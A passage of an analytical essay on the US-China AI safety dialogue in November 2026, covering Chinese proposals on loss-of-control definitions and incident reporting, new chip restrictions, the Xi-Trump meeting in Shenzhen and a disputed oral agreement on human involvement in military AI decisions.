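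Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from two presidents gives "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. China was badly placed to do this through CnAISDA, which did not test models and had an unclear relationship to the government. Tsinghua University published a commentary complaining that Beijing had not publicly set out its aims for the dialogue and was leaving much of the agenda to the Americans. If Beijing had wanted the talks mainly for prestige, it would probably have done more to present its own programme, as it did with WAICO.

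Some Chinese aims did appear in Chinese, for readers at home. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that people close to the Chinese negotiators expected to discuss specific problems in November. It calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents each country must report, how fast and in what detail, with consequences for a country that fails to do so. These proposals are more practical than anything Chinese officials said at Bletchley, but they aren't official policy, and the government might refuse such duties.

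### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

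Washington had tightened its chip controls just before a meeting on AI, as it had two weeks before Bletchley. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention chips.

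China kept talking about AI safety even as its access to chips got worse, which is modest evidence against the idea that it talked in order to get better chips. But it had other things to gain. The two countries had extended their tariff truce into January 2027, and CNA's analysts thought Beijing valued Trump as a check on harder-line politicians in Washington. The AI dialogue was also part of the trade negotiations, led by the same two men, so Chinese officials had reasons unrelated to runaway agents to keep it friendly.

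The two governments again gave different accounts. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on weapons. The site also asked what "involved" would mean, since a commander might approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

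If Bessent was right, the understanding is much broader than the one on nuclear weapons. It would constrain China's army, which wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, according to an Atlantic Council analyst interviewed by VOA. That could be a real sacrifice for China. But the promise was oral, only the American side has reported it, and it came with no definition and no means of checking, so it is very weak evidence. Trump offered little more, declaring during the same visit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times, thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

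The officials were to meet again on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan. An agreement to report incidents would reveal the most about China's concern, because a Chinese laboratory that lost control of an agent would have to tell its government quickly, and its government would have to tell Washington, which could use the news to justify further restrictions on chips.
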